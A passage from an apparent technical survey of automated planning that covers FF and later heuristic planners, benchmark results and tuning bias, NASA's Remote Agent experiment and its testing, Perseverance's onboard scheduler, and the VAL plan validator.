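| 8 | van at C, parcel at A | 0 | 0 |

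The first search has to look three actions ahead before the estimate drops from 4 to 3, and the second has to look three ahead before it drops again. The last two drives each lower it immediately. FF's initial estimate is far too low, but it still finds a shortest plan.

Hoffmann and Nebel added two rules for tasks in which the order of the goals matters. Before searching, FF looks for pairs of goals where it should achieve one before the other. During the search, it discards any state where it has just achieved a goal that the relaxed plan would delete. This stops it from putting A onto B while B still has to move. But in the delivery task, the van achieves "van at C" when it arrives to fetch the parcel, and the relaxed plan then includes driving away. FF would discard that state, and with it every way of reaching the parcel, unless the first rule had already put the parcel's delivery ahead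 of the van's final position.

When enforced hill-climbing fails, FF discards its progress and starts over with greedy best-first search, which always continues from the unexplored state with the lowest estimate found so far. This search considers all actions and uses neither goal rule. It is slower, but given enough time and memory it finds a plan if one exists.

### What FF achieved in 2000

The automatic track had five domains, and each planner had half an hour per task.

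| Domain | FF's performance | Average length of FF's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | One of the two fastest planners | 105% of STAN's, which were usually the shortest |
| Blocks World | Solved about two-thirds of the larger tasks; System R solved all | 96% of System R's |
| Schedule (assigning jobs to machines) | Faster than all others by many orders of magnitude | 116% of the shortest possible |
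| Freecell (a card game) | The only planner to solve full-size games, four out of five | Similar to its rivals' |
| Miconic (lifts) | Fastest of the three planners that could handle the full version | 111% of the shortest possible |

In Miconic, the two slower planners guaranteed optimal plans, so the comparison favors FF. FF's speed varied greatly in Blocks World. It solved one 50-block task in 1.27 seconds, compared with 892 seconds for System R, but failed on others of similar size.

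FF and HSP used the same relaxation, so Hoffmann and Nebel tested which of FF's additions explained the difference in performance. They built eight planners by switching the new estimate, enforced hill-climbing and helpful actions on and off, and ran them on 939 tasks from 20 domains. Helpful actions and enforced hill-climbing contributed most. In Schedule, the average time fell from 135.5 seconds with all three off to 13.8 with all three on, counting each failure as 150 seconds.

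Restricting a search to helpful actions could also make it fail. In the briefcase domain, all four planners that did this failed on every task, probably because taking an object out of the briefcase never counts as helpful, although the real plan depends on it. A relaxed plan ignores delete effects, so a paycheck carried to the office is also still at home, and taking it out achieves nothing the relaxed plan needs. The complete FF solved such tasks in under a second, presumably because its second search also considers unhelpful actions.

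### Where the relaxation misleads

To find out why the relaxation worked so well, Hoffmann analysed 30 benchmark domains, including all those from the first four competitions. He assumed that the planner could always compute the exact length of the shortest relaxed plan, and looked for three kinds of difficulty.

A dead end is a state from which no plan reaches the goal. The relaxation reveals some dead ends, because a task with no relaxed plan has no real plan. In 24 of the 30 domains, it reveals all of them. A local minimum is a region from which the search can't lower the estimate without first raising it. In 17 of the 24 domains, the number of steps needed to escape from one has a fixed limit, however large the task. The last obstacle is a flat stretch, such as the first three rows of the delivery table. In 12 of the 17 domains, there is also a limit on how far the search must go to leave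 one. In these 12 domains, enforced hill-climbing with exact relaxed distances takes polynomial time.

FF excelled in 11 of the 12 domains, even though it uses approximate distances. The exception was an artificial puzzle about philosophers who share forks, where the proven limit is 31 steps, too many for breadth-first search to handle quickly. The delivery domain would not qualify if its roads could be any length, because the flat stretch grows with the distance the van has to drive.

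Hoffmann's example of a local minimum is a Blocks World task in which B stands on A and the robot arm is holding C. B has to end up on the table, with C on top of it. Without delete effects, B stays clear even when C is on it, so the relaxed plan puts C onto B immediately and then moves B to the table. The real plan puts C down first, which raises the estimate from 3 to 4.

Resources cause worse problems. Suppose the van only has to bring the parcel to A and has fuel for exactly four drives, with one atom for each fuel level. If it drives to B and back for no reason, it has fuel for only two more drives and can no longer deliver the parcel. The estimate is still 4, because relaxed drives don't use up fuel. The 1998 domain Mystery works like this, and Unpop found plans for four of its tasks that FF left unsolved. In Airport, the relaxation allows two aircraft that block each other to pass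 through each other.

Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, isn't among Hoffmann's 30 domains but causes the same kind of trouble. A box against a wall can only slide along it, because the player can't get between the box and the wall to push the box away. If two boxes are against the same wall and there is only one marked square along it, the puzzle can't be solved. In the relaxed task, the square stays free after the first box arrives, so both boxes fit. A planner can therefore search a huge number of such positions without detecting that they are hopeless.

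The choice of model can also create or remove these problems. One common version of Blocks World has separate actions for picking a block up and putting it down, and its local minima can be arbitrarily deep. Another version moves a block in a single action and has no local minima. FF is much faster on the second version, although both describe the same blocks.

### Variables, landmarks and new atoms

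Fast Downward, which shared first place with SGPlan in the 2004 competition's track for classical satisficing planning, starts by rewriting the task. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) describes how it replaces true-or-false atoms with many-valued variables of the kind Rintanen found missing from PDDL models. The delivery task needs only two variables, one with three values for the van and one with four for the parcel.

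The rewritten task also shows which variables depend on which. The van can move wherever the parcel is, but the parcel can move only if the van is in the right place. Fast Downward's original estimate, the causal graph heuristic, follows these dependencies. For the parcel to get from C into the van, the van must be at C, which takes two drives and a load. For the parcel to get from the van to A, the van must be back at A, which takes two more drives and an unload. That makes 6 actions, and moving the van from its starting point to C adds 2. The total of 8 is correct, whereas the relaxed plan gave 4. But with three parcels, the heuristic counts three separate round trips and gives 18 instead of 10. If variables depend on each other in a circle, the heuristic has to ignore some preconditions to break it.

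Helmert found that two flawed heuristics can work better together than either does alone. Fast Downward can keep a separate queue of states for each heuristic and take states from the queues in turn, so where one heuristic's estimates are flat, the other's may still indicate progress. It also gives priority to actions similar to FF's helpful actions, without discarding the rest.

Landmarks provide another kind of estimate. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. In the delivery task, "van at B", "van at C" and "parcel in van" are landmarks, in that order. "Van at A" and "parcel in van" must be true together immediately before "parcel at A" becomes true, so the van has to bring the parcel back to A, which the delete relaxation overlooks.

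Richter and Westphal built LAMA on top of Fast Downward (*The LAMA Planner*, 2010). To choose which state to expand next, LAMA alternates between FF's relaxed-plan estimate and a count of the landmarks that the plan still has to reach, including any that it will need again. Once it has found a plan, it keeps searching for plans with a lower total action cost until time runs out. It won the satisficing track in 2008 and 2011.

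Width-based planners rely less on distance estimates and more on novelty. The simplest version is the width search from the first section, limited to single atoms. In the delivery task, it reaches C and loads the parcel but then stops, because driving to B with the parcel produces no new atom. "Van at B" and "parcel in van" have both been true before, but never together, so a search that looks for new pairs of atoms continues and finds the plan. Best-first width search, which did well in the 2018 competition, uses novelty to rank states instead of discarding them. It combines this ranking with a count of unachieved goals, so it can explore in directions that a misleading distance estimate would rule out.

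### Finding the cheapest plan

Optimal planners can't use most of these shortcuts. They have to prove that no better plan exists, and FF's estimate and LAMA's landmark count can both be too high.

Many of the strongest optimal planners use abstractions, simplified tasks small enough to solve completely in advance. If a planner ignores the parcel, the van needs two drives to reach C. If it ignores the van, the parcel needs a load and an unload to reach A. Both estimates are 2, and the planner can safely add them because no action counts towards both. If an action would count twice, cost partitioning divides its cost between the abstractions so that the sum stays admissible. Scorpion, one of the leading optimal planners, combines many abstractions this way.

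LM-cut, another admissible heuristic, finds sets of actions where every plan must use at least one action from each set, then adds up the lowest action cost in each set. Potential heuristics assign each atom a weight and sum the weights of the true atoms, which takes almost no time. A paper by Corrêa, Dold and Helmert on potential heuristics was runner-up for the ICAPS best paper award in 2026.

Some optimal planners improve the search itself. Symbolic search stores a large set of states in one compact diagram and applies an action to the whole set at once. Ragnarok, which won the 2023 optimal track, is a portfolio planner that divides its time among symbolic search, A*-style search and two other approaches.

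### Are general planners tuned to their benchmarks?

While developing FF, Hoffmann and Nebel watched it run on eight familiar domains, including Logistics, Blocks World and Gripper, and changed the design according to what they saw. They acknowledged that this biased FF towards those domains.

The bias didn't stop FF from doing well elsewhere. Three of the five domains in the 2000 competition weren't among the eight, and they include Schedule, where it had its largest lead. It did fail on a domain built to defeat it. Each task encodes a random logical formula, and the planner has to choose true or false for each variable. FF solved only the small formulas and two of the larger ones, because its estimate just counted how many variables still had no value. Blackbox, which uses a SAT solver, scaled best. FF works in many domains it wasn't designed for, provided they have the simple structure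 that Hoffmann later identified.

For *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) got 29 planners from 1998 to 2023 running on modern computers and tested them on 42 competition domains, with tasks enlarged to challenge current planners. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per task.

| Planner | Competition year | Tasks solved | Of these, in domains from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
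| HSP | 1998 | 37 | 0 |
| FF | 2000 | 537 | 53 |
| Fast Downward | 2004 | 379 | 0 |
| LAMA (first version) | 2008 | 644 | 79 |
| LAMA (second version) | 2011 | 781 | 90 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | 926 | 108 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 | 116 |

No planner beat FF's total until LAMA in 2008. In the domains introduced that year, FF solved 119 tasks and the first version of LAMA solved 118, although FF was finished eight years earlier. Old planners are still the best in a few domains. System R, from 2000, solves all 30 tasks in a domain about laboratory conveyor belts, where almost no other planner solves more than 20.

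The totals favour recent planners in one respect, because Levitron's developers could have studied all 42 domains and FF's developers only the earliest. Lequen and colleagues also left out the SGPlan family, which had won several prizes, after confirming from the source code of its 2008 entry that it relied on knowledge about particular domains.

The 2023 competition was a fairer test, since all seven of its classical domains were new. They included Rubik's Cube, a board game with a shifting maze, and the layout of quantum circuits. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports 65 entries from 23 teams. The optimal track counted solved tasks. The satisficing track gave higher scores for lower-cost plans, and the agile track for finding plans faster, with at most one point per task.

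| Track | Winner | Score (of 140) | Organisers' baseline | Score (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Ragnarok | 77 | Blind search | 50 |
| | | | LM-cut | 34 |
| Satisficing | Scorpion Maidu and Levitron | 71.9 and 71.8 | LAMA | 68.8 |
| Agile | DecStar | 40.25 | LAMA | 40.28 |

LAMA, by then twelve years old, scored higher than every competitor in the agile track. On the museum's familiar domains, Levitron solved 22 per cent more tasks than LAMA, but on the new domains its satisficing score was only 4 per cent higher. This doesn't prove that later planners lead because of tuning, since the two measures differ and seven domains is a small sample, but it is a reason to doubt that the steady rise in the museum's table would be as steep on unfamiliar problems.

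The results for optimal planning are more encouraging for recent work, although blind search, which doesn't estimate the distance to the goal, solved 16 more tasks than LM-cut. Half of that difference comes from Rubik's Cube, whose model uses conditional effects and where LM-cut scored zero. The other half suggests that a good estimate can take too long to compute.

No planner did well in every domain. The joint winners of the satisficing track scored no points in the shifting maze, while a planner that finished near the bottom scored 14 of the 20 points there. Because the maze can change, the robot may eventually move between almost any two squares, and a planner that grounds its actions in advance has to list all these moves. Fišer and Pommerening (2023), in *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, asked researchers not to conclude that only the winners were state of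 the art.

Planners' performance also depended on how the model was written. The original model of Slitherlink, a logic puzzle, had goals requiring certain atoms to be false, and very few planners could solve any of its tasks. They did much better on the same puzzle after the organisers' software rewrote those goals.

According to the International Planning Competition's website, the organisers of the 2026 numeric tracks kept all domains and problems secret until they ran the planners, so that nobody could tune a planner to them. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *GOALS@ICAPS Recap* reports that the organisers presented the results at that year's ICAPS conference.

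### Heuristics learned from small tasks

FF computes its estimate from the model each time and doesn't learn from deliveries it has already planned. To build a learned heuristic, a program solves many small tasks from one domain, records how far each state was from the goal, and trains a function to predict that distance. The function has to work for tasks with far more vans and parcels than the training tasks had. A common solution is to represent each state as a graph of objects and the relations between them, because a graph neural network can process graphs of any size. By 2026, researchers were extending this approach to tasks with numbers.

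Other systems learn rules for what to do rather than estimates. The method in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* solves small tasks one goal at a time and works backwards through each plan to find which conditions made it succeed. It then replaces the specific objects with variables. A planner can follow the resulting rules directly or use them to narrow its search. The search rules that Drexler and colleagues obtained from a language model serve a similar purpose.

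The learning program in these systems is general, but each heuristic or set of rules it produces applies to one domain. That suits a company that plans deliveries every day with the same model. It is less useful for a newly described domain, because there are no solved tasks to learn from until another planner produces them. If the company adds fuel limits to its model, the old training data no longer give the right distances, while FF can use the new model immediately.

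## Planners in space: Remote Agent in 1999 and Perseverance since 2023

FF stops once it has found a plan. On a robot or a spacecraft, another program must then carry out the plan in a world that may not match the model. In the 1980s, some researchers concluded that planning over a model was the wrong way to produce sensible behaviour. When NASA let a planner control a spacecraft in 1999, it paired the planner with programs that could react to events.

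### Robots without a planner

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected to Shakey's cycle of sensing the world, updating a model, making a plan and acting. The cycle is slow, and the model may be out of date before the robot moves. From 1986, Brooks built robots with no planner and no central model. Layers in their programs connected sensors almost directly to motors. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander around, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, and if a higher layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles.

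Brooks's other objection would apply even if planning took no time. Somebody who describes a delivery as a van, a parcel and three places has to decide that the weather and the traffic don't matter. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks argued that deciding what to leave out is the hard part of intelligence, and that in classical AI a person does it before the program starts.

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, made a related argument with Pengi, a 1987 program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. The bees move unpredictably, so a long plan would soon fail. Pengi chose each move from the current scene, using rules about "the bee that is chasing me" rather than about a particular bee. Agre and Chapman still saw a use for plans, which they compared to directions from a friend that people interpret as they go along.

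Reacting works well when the current situation shows what to do next. A spacecraft that has to photograph an asteroid may need more than an hour to turn towards it. It must stop its engine first, and it can't turn while communicating with Earth. Its current sensor readings wouldn't indicate that it is time to start turning.

By the early 1990s, several groups had combined the two approaches in layers. In these systems, a planner works out what to do over the next hours or days, an executive starts each step and reacts when something goes wrong, and fast control programs run the hardware. Shakey's PLANEX was an early executive. Erann Gat built one such layered system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and later developed the language for the executive on Deep Space 1.

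### Commanding a spacecraft with goals

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies, including an ion engine and a control program called Remote Agent. Ground staff normally send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands, which they have checked against its operating rules. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains how ground staff could send Remote Agent goals instead. The experiment had only two goals, which were to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

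| Part of Remote Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mission manager | Stores the goals for the whole experiment and selects those for the next period |
| Planner | Turns the selected goals into a plan of activities |
| Executive | Breaks each activity down into commands, sends them and checks the results |
| Livingstone | Works out the condition of each device and suggests repairs |

Remote Agent needs pictures of asteroids to find the spacecraft's position. The planner gets a list of which asteroids to use from the navigation software, then adds an activity for taking the pictures and a turn if the camera isn't pointing the right way. The attitude control software, which keeps the spacecraft pointing in the right direction, gives the planner the length of time the turn will take. The executive then breaks "take pictures" down into individual commands and makes sure the camera stays on.

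Suppose the executive switches the camera on, but a sensor shows no current. Livingstone models each device as a small set of conditions, such as on, off, stuck on and stuck off for a switch. It looks for the most likely combination of conditions that fits both the commands and the sensor readings. The switch may have missed the command, or the sensor may be broken. Livingstone then suggests a repair, such as sending the command again. None of this needs to involve the planner, because the plan leaves some spare time for each activity.

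If no repair works, the executive abandons the plan, puts the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requests a new plan that accounts for the broken switch. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce one, which would be far too slow for a robot in a busy corridor but is usually acceptable for a spacecraft between planets.

The executive and Livingstone also had to consider the rest of the plan when they reacted. On Deep Space 1, the mechanism that steered the engine nozzle shared a circuit board with the one that turned the solar panels. Restarting the board could fix a communication fault in the engine's mechanism, but it also interrupted control of the panels.

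### Tokens on timelines

In STRIPS, "the van is at C" is a fact and "load the parcel at C" is an action. Remote Agent's planner uses a single structure, the token, for both. A token has a start time, an end time and usually some parameters. The tokens for one part of the system, such as the engine or the camera, follow one another on a timeline.

Jónsson, Morris and colleagues (2000), in *Planning in Interplanetary Space*, give several reasons for dropping the distinction between actions and states. Firing an engine in a certain direction can be treated as an action that requires the spacecraft to point that way, or as a state that implies it. Some states also take work to maintain. A spacecraft keeps pointing at an asteroid only if its control software holds it there.

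Each type of token has a rule that specifies which other tokens must come just before it, just after it or at the same time. The table shows simplified versions of two of Deep Space 1's rules, and the delivery example written in the same notation.

| Domain | Token | Just before | Throughout | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 | thrust in direction d | engine on standby | spacecraft pointing in direction d | engine on standby |
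| Deep Space 1 | turn from a to b | pointing at a | – | pointing at b |
| Delivery | drive from x to y | van at x | – | van at y |
| Delivery | load at x | parcel at x | van at x | parcel in van |
| Delivery | unload at x | parcel in van | van at x | parcel at x |

The rule for thrusting also reserves 2,416 watts. The "throughout" column serves the same purpose as the "over all" conditions that PDDL2.1 introduced a few years later. An ordinary timeline has exactly one token at any moment, so the van can't be in two places at once, even without a delete effect.

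The planner starts with an incomplete plan that contains the initial state and the goals. In the delivery example, the parcel's timeline would begin with "at C" and have to end with "at A". The token "at A" needs "unload at A" just before it, which in turn needs "in van" before it and "van at A" on the van's timeline. The planner adds tokens until every rule is satisfied, and goes back to an earlier choice when it gets stuck. This is close to the partial-order planning of the late 1980s. The finished plan gives a range of possible times for each token, so if a turn takes longer than expected, the executive can start the next activity later without breaking the plan.

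Jónsson and colleagues proved that some sequence of choices in this procedure leads to a plan whenever one exists. But the procedure couldn't find the plans needed for the flight on its own. All of Remote Agent had to run in 32 megabytes of memory on a 25-megahertz processor that it shared with the flight software. The team therefore wrote rules by hand for which gap to fill first and what to try. One rule made the planner put the token for switching on the camera in the earliest possible place. With these rules, the planner examined 649 partial plans to build a plan of 154 tokens; perfect choices would have required about 415. Some rules excluded alternatives completely, so the planner could now miss a plan that existed.

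Like PDDL's designers, Jónsson and colleagues wanted to keep planning advice out of the model, but found this difficult. They had to add an extra timeline to track total thrust, as well as variables whose only purpose was to steer the search. The resulting model was so fragile that the planner often ran out of time or memory when the team changed the test scenario.

### Five days in May 1999

The team had prepared a 12-hour test and a six-day test. In March 1999, the managers of Deep Space 1 decided that Remote Agent must not switch the camera off, because doing so would affect the camera's temperature, and limited the use of the engine to 12 hours. The team compressed the six-day test into two days. In early May, an unrelated fault on the spacecraft used up some of the time reserved for the experiment, and everyone agreed to skip the 12-hour test.

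Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May. An identical planner was running on Earth, and the team soon noticed that the one in space was backtracking much more. This happened because the spacecraft's asteroid file differed from the copy on the ground, so the two planners were solving slightly different problems. The planner on the spacecraft still produced a correct plan.

The team then sent Remote Agent false readings that made the camera's switch appear stuck on. The executive tried several times to switch the camera off, then requested a new plan. The planner made one that left the camera on. But at about seven on Tuesday morning, the ion engine was still running when Remote Agent should have stopped it. The executive had frozen, although the rest of Remote Agent and the spacecraft were fine. The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information and then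 ended the test. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, estimates that the experiment had met 70 per cent of its objectives by then.

By late that afternoon, they had found the cause. Two tasks within the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reconstructs how this could happen. The first task checks for a new signal before going to sleep, and the problem arises if the signal arrives immediately after the check.

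| Step | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks for a new signal and finds none | Still working |
| 2 | About to go to sleep | Sends the signal |
| 3 | Goes to sleep, having missed the signal | Waits for a reply |
| 4 | Waits for a signal that has already come | Waits for a reply that will never come |

The usual remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt. The programmers should have put the check and the decision to sleep inside one. The planner and its model had nothing to do with the failure.

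The team wrote a correction, but the managers didn't want to send up code that had been tested so little. They thought the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again within a few hours. Instead, the team designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and tested it overnight. It ran on Friday 21 May. This time, a message about the engine's state was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's record of that state was wrong. The error was harmless, and Bernard and colleagues never found its cause. The run met the remaining 30 per cent of the objectives.

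Remote Agent met all its objectives, but these only required it to demonstrate capabilities, such as making a new plan after a failure, during the experiment. The failures were simulated, and the team had chosen them in advance. The two real faults were in the software around the planner. The experiment proved that an onboard planner could control a spacecraft, but a few days of operation were not enough to measure its reliability.

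### An error that testing missed

The deadlock hadn't occurred in more than 300 hours of system tests on the ground. It depended on exactly when the computer switched from one task to another, which testers couldn't control.

A model checker can find such errors because it checks every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program. In 1997, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used one called SPIN on part of the executive. They found five errors, one of which had exactly the same pattern as the later deadlock. A task checked for new events, found none and began waiting, but it missed any event that arrived between the check and the wait. The faulty code that flew in 1999 was in a different part of the executive, and the programmers wrote it after this analysis ended.

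After the flight, the Ames group tried to find the deadlock themselves over a weekend. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and others turned these into a small model without being told where the error might be. The model checker found the deadlock. The test wasn't completely blind, because the group had heard that the problem involved communication between two processes, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997.

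Havelund and colleagues make a good case for model checking, but it was laborious. In the 1997 analysis, just turning the relevant part of a 3,000-line program into a 500-line model took about 12 person-weeks. The simplification was informal, so it could have removed errors as well as detail.

### Testing a planner with billions of inputs

The planner could fail by finding no plan in time or by finding one that broke the spacecraft's rules. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* how they tested for both kinds of failure. They reduced the input to 20 parameters, such as the start time of the plan, the condition of the camera and the length of a turn, and chose between two and ten values for each. That still left about 30 billion combinations, some of them impossible.

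The testers used two methods to choose a small number of tests. In the all-pairs method, any two values of different parameters occur together in at least one test. For four parameters with three values each, nine tests can cover every pair, while covering every combination takes 81. The all-values method starts with a case that is known to work and changes one parameter at a time. If a test fails, the tester knows which change was responsible.

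To judge the plans, the team wrote a list of requirements in English, had spacecraft engineers review it, and translated it into logic. A program then checked every plan against the logical version, and another check made sure the plans followed the planner's own model.

Smith and colleagues write that running and analysing 289 cases took six work-weeks, although their breakdown of the cases adds up to 267. The computer runs took about half a day of this. The testers spent three weeks updating and debugging the test cases and tools, mostly because the model and its input format kept changing. They spent another week and a half reading the results.

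| Type of bug | Found by all-values tests | Found only by all-pairs tests | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface with other software | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planner's reasoning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

Together, the two methods found 129 bugs. They caught 74 of the 84 known bugs that led to a missing or incorrect plan, but only about half of those in the interfaces and the engine. Nobody knows how many bugs they missed. Testers of ordinary software can measure coverage, for example by counting the lines of code their tests have run. Smith and colleagues knew of no such measure for a planning model, so they couldn't tell which of its rules they had tested properly. They chose the values for each parameter largely by intuition.

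Some of these choices were wrong. The longest turn in the tests took 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. Another bug appeared only with certain combinations of three values: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. Testing every pair of values doesn't reliably catch such a bug, and the team found this one by chance.

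Compressing the scenario from six days to two caused further trouble, because it removed the idle time between activities that had made planning easy. Smith and colleagues write in one place that the new scenario exposed no new bugs, and in another that it led to new failures to find a plan. The accounts by Nayak and Bernard support the second statement. At this late stage, the team concentrated on whether the planner could make a new plan whenever it might need one. Two days contain 172,800 seconds, each a possible starting time. The team worked out 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at and around them. The tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of starting times, or roughly 14 minutes in total over the two days.

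The team didn't correct every bug it found late. From January 1999, a board of senior members had to approve every change, and it rejected 18 of 66 requests. A correction to the model could have unexpected effects elsewhere, and the team had no time to repeat all the tests, so it was often safer to leave the bug alone and keep the spacecraft out of the situation that triggered it.

Smith and colleagues would have preferred to prove that the model could never lead to a plan that broke the requirements. They thought such a proof might be possible for some requirements, but that the problem was "almost certainly undecidable in general". Even a proof would only have shown that the model's plans met the requirements as written. The engineers might have forgotten a requirement, or the testers might have mistranslated one into logic.

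### A simpler planner on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021. For more than two years, staff on Earth set the time of each activity in advance. They couldn't predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they allowed extra time and energy. When an activity finished early, the rover was often idle until the next one was due.

Since 5 October 2023, a program on the rover has adjusted the schedule as the day goes on. People on Earth still choose the activities and decide how much freedom the rover has in timing them. According to Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, the onboard planner makes a new schedule in any of these cases:

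- A new plan from Earth takes effect.
- The rover wakes up.
- An activity fails, or other software blocks or stops it.
- An activity ends earlier or later than expected by more than a set amount.
- A timer runs out, which happens about once an hour while the rover is awake.

The planner schedules activities one at a time, in order of priority. Unlike Remote Agent's planner, it never moves an activity it has already scheduled. Suppose the rover has free time at ten o'clock and at noon. The highest-priority activity is a photograph that could be taken at either time, and the planner schedules it for ten. If the next activity is a measurement that can be made only at ten, the planner leaves it out, even though moving the photograph to noon would make room for both.

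In return, scheduling takes a predictable amount of time. The developers proved that the program always finishes, and calculated that its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of activities. They replaced the calculation of how long to heat a device with a table so that they could guarantee this step would finish too. The ground staff know the order in which the planner will place activities, so they can anticipate cases like the photograph and the measurement.

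JPL began a formal test campaign in October 2021. The testers mostly checked individual functions of the planner, but they also took plans that Perseverance had already carried out on Mars and converted them into the new format. They had hundreds of these real plans, whereas Remote Agent's testers had to invent variations on a scenario that nobody had flown. Software tools also searched the code for common programming errors. Between May and July 2023, the planner controlled the rover in three short trials. More than 150 staff took a training course before regular use began.

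By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 Martian days and had revised the schedule 10,688 times, or about 16 times per Martian day. Chien reports very few faults, none of which forced the team to go back to the old method. This is much stronger evidence of reliability than Remote Agent's few days of operation, although the planning problem on Mars is easier.

It is harder to measure how much the planner has improved the rover's work. Ground staff can now add optional activities, which the rover carries out only if it has time and energy to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96 per cent of these activities succeeded, and that they added about 7.7 per cent to the regular ones. The 7.7 per cent doesn't include the days the rover no longer spends recharging. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet*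 (Aerospace America, October 2026) reported a paper's finding that the planner had increased the rover's science productivity by more than 10 per cent. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, attribute the benefit to less wasted time and energy. The two percentages are compatible, but any such estimate depends on what the rover would have done under the old method, which can't be observed.

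*Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, on 8 and 10 December 2025, for which another kind of AI, a generative model, chose the waypoints, the points the rover passes through. People normally choose them by studying images of the ground. The model was Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. A bad route can strand a rover permanently, as happened when Spirit, an earlier rover, drove into a sand trap in 2009. JPL's engineers therefore tested the commands on a simulated copy of Perseverance before sending them to Mars. The route planning took place on Earth and was separate from the onboard planner, which schedules drives but doesn't choose their routes.

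### What another mission could reuse

Bernard and colleagues say that future missions could use Remote Agent's reasoning engines unchanged and would need only new models. PDDL separates the planner from the model in the same way. This separation holds for the planner's basic search procedure, the core of the executive and Livingstone's method of diagnosis, none of which contains knowledge of ion engines or asteroids. But the rules that guided the search were specific to Deep Space 1, and without them the planner was too slow to use. A new mission would also have to connect the planner to its own navigation and attitude control software.

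The engines weren't quite finished products either. By 2000, their developers had rewritten them in other programming languages or were doing so. The general part of the planner was still useful beyond one mission, though on Earth rather than in space. From 2004, its successor, EUROPA, helped ground staff plan the work of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

The parts of Remote Agent that were specific to the mission took a lot of work. The planner, the executive and Livingstone each had their own model of the spacecraft, and a different team wrote each one, so anyone who wanted to know how Remote Agent operated the camera had to ask three people. The problem reports also suggest that the models needed more attention than the engines. Bernard and colleagues attribute about 45 per cent of the planner's 233 reports to its model and fewer than 10 per cent to its engine, though Smith and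 colleagues, who classified the bugs differently, attribute a larger share to the engine. Even writing the goals was difficult, and only one or two people on the team could do it. Bernard and colleagues recommended tools that would let spacecraft engineers write the models themselves.

Perseverance's planner is less general. It places activities one after another, a method that would work for many scheduling problems, and staff send it new activities for each plan. But it also contains methods developed for the rover's needs. Motors and instruments have to warm up before use, which takes longer on a cold morning and uses less energy if two neighbouring devices share the heat. Staying awake uses more power than the rover generates, so the planner also has to schedule sleep. A domain-independent planner would get such facts from its model, but here they are partly built into the code. Using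 the planner on a spacecraft with different heating and power systems would probably mean changing that code as well as the activity descriptions.

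## VAL and its successors: checking that a plan is correct

Remote Agent's testers wrote their own program for checking plans. Researchers who work with PDDL usually use VAL, a plan validator that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox developed for the 2002 planning competition. It reads a domain file, a problem file and a plan, and determines whether the plan reaches the goal according to the two files.

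### Replaying the plan

To check a classical plan, a validator starts in the initial state, tests the preconditions of the first action, applies its effects and moves on to the next action. After the last action it tests the goal. It never has to choose between actions, so a plan with ten times as many actions takes roughly ten times as long to check. Finding a plan, by contrast, is PSPACE-complete.

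Suppose somebody writes a plan for the delivery example and forgets the last drive.

| Step | Action | Are the preconditions true? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drive from A to B | Yes | van at B, parcel at C |
| 2 | drive from B to C | Yes | van at C, parcel at C |
| 3 | load at C | Yes | van at C, parcel in van |
| 4 | drive from C to B | Yes | van at B, parcel in van |
| 5 | unload at A | No: the van is at B | – |

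The validator rejects the plan at step 5. If the last step were "unload at B", every action would be possible, and the plan would fail only at the goal test.

In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes an option that also lists what would have to change. If step 5 fails because the van is at B instead of A, the advice would be to make "van at A" true before that step. This helps most when an action has a long precondition and only one part of it is false, such as the requirement that a factory machine be switched on. The advice doesn't include how to make the condition true, and working that out is, in the worst case, a planning problem in itself. But if only one action could do it, such as driving from B to A, Howey, Long and Fox's repair software inserts that action.

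Howey and Long (2003) report in *Validating plans with continuous effects* that entrants in the 2002 competition produced more than 5,000 plans, so the organisers needed an automatic check. The entrants also used VAL to debug their planners and to find out what PDDL2.1 meant. Fox and Long had published a mathematical definition, but Howey and colleagues remark that few people read such definitions in detail and even fewer understand all of them. A developer who was unsure about a rule could write a small plan and see whether VAL accepted it.

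### Durations and continuous change

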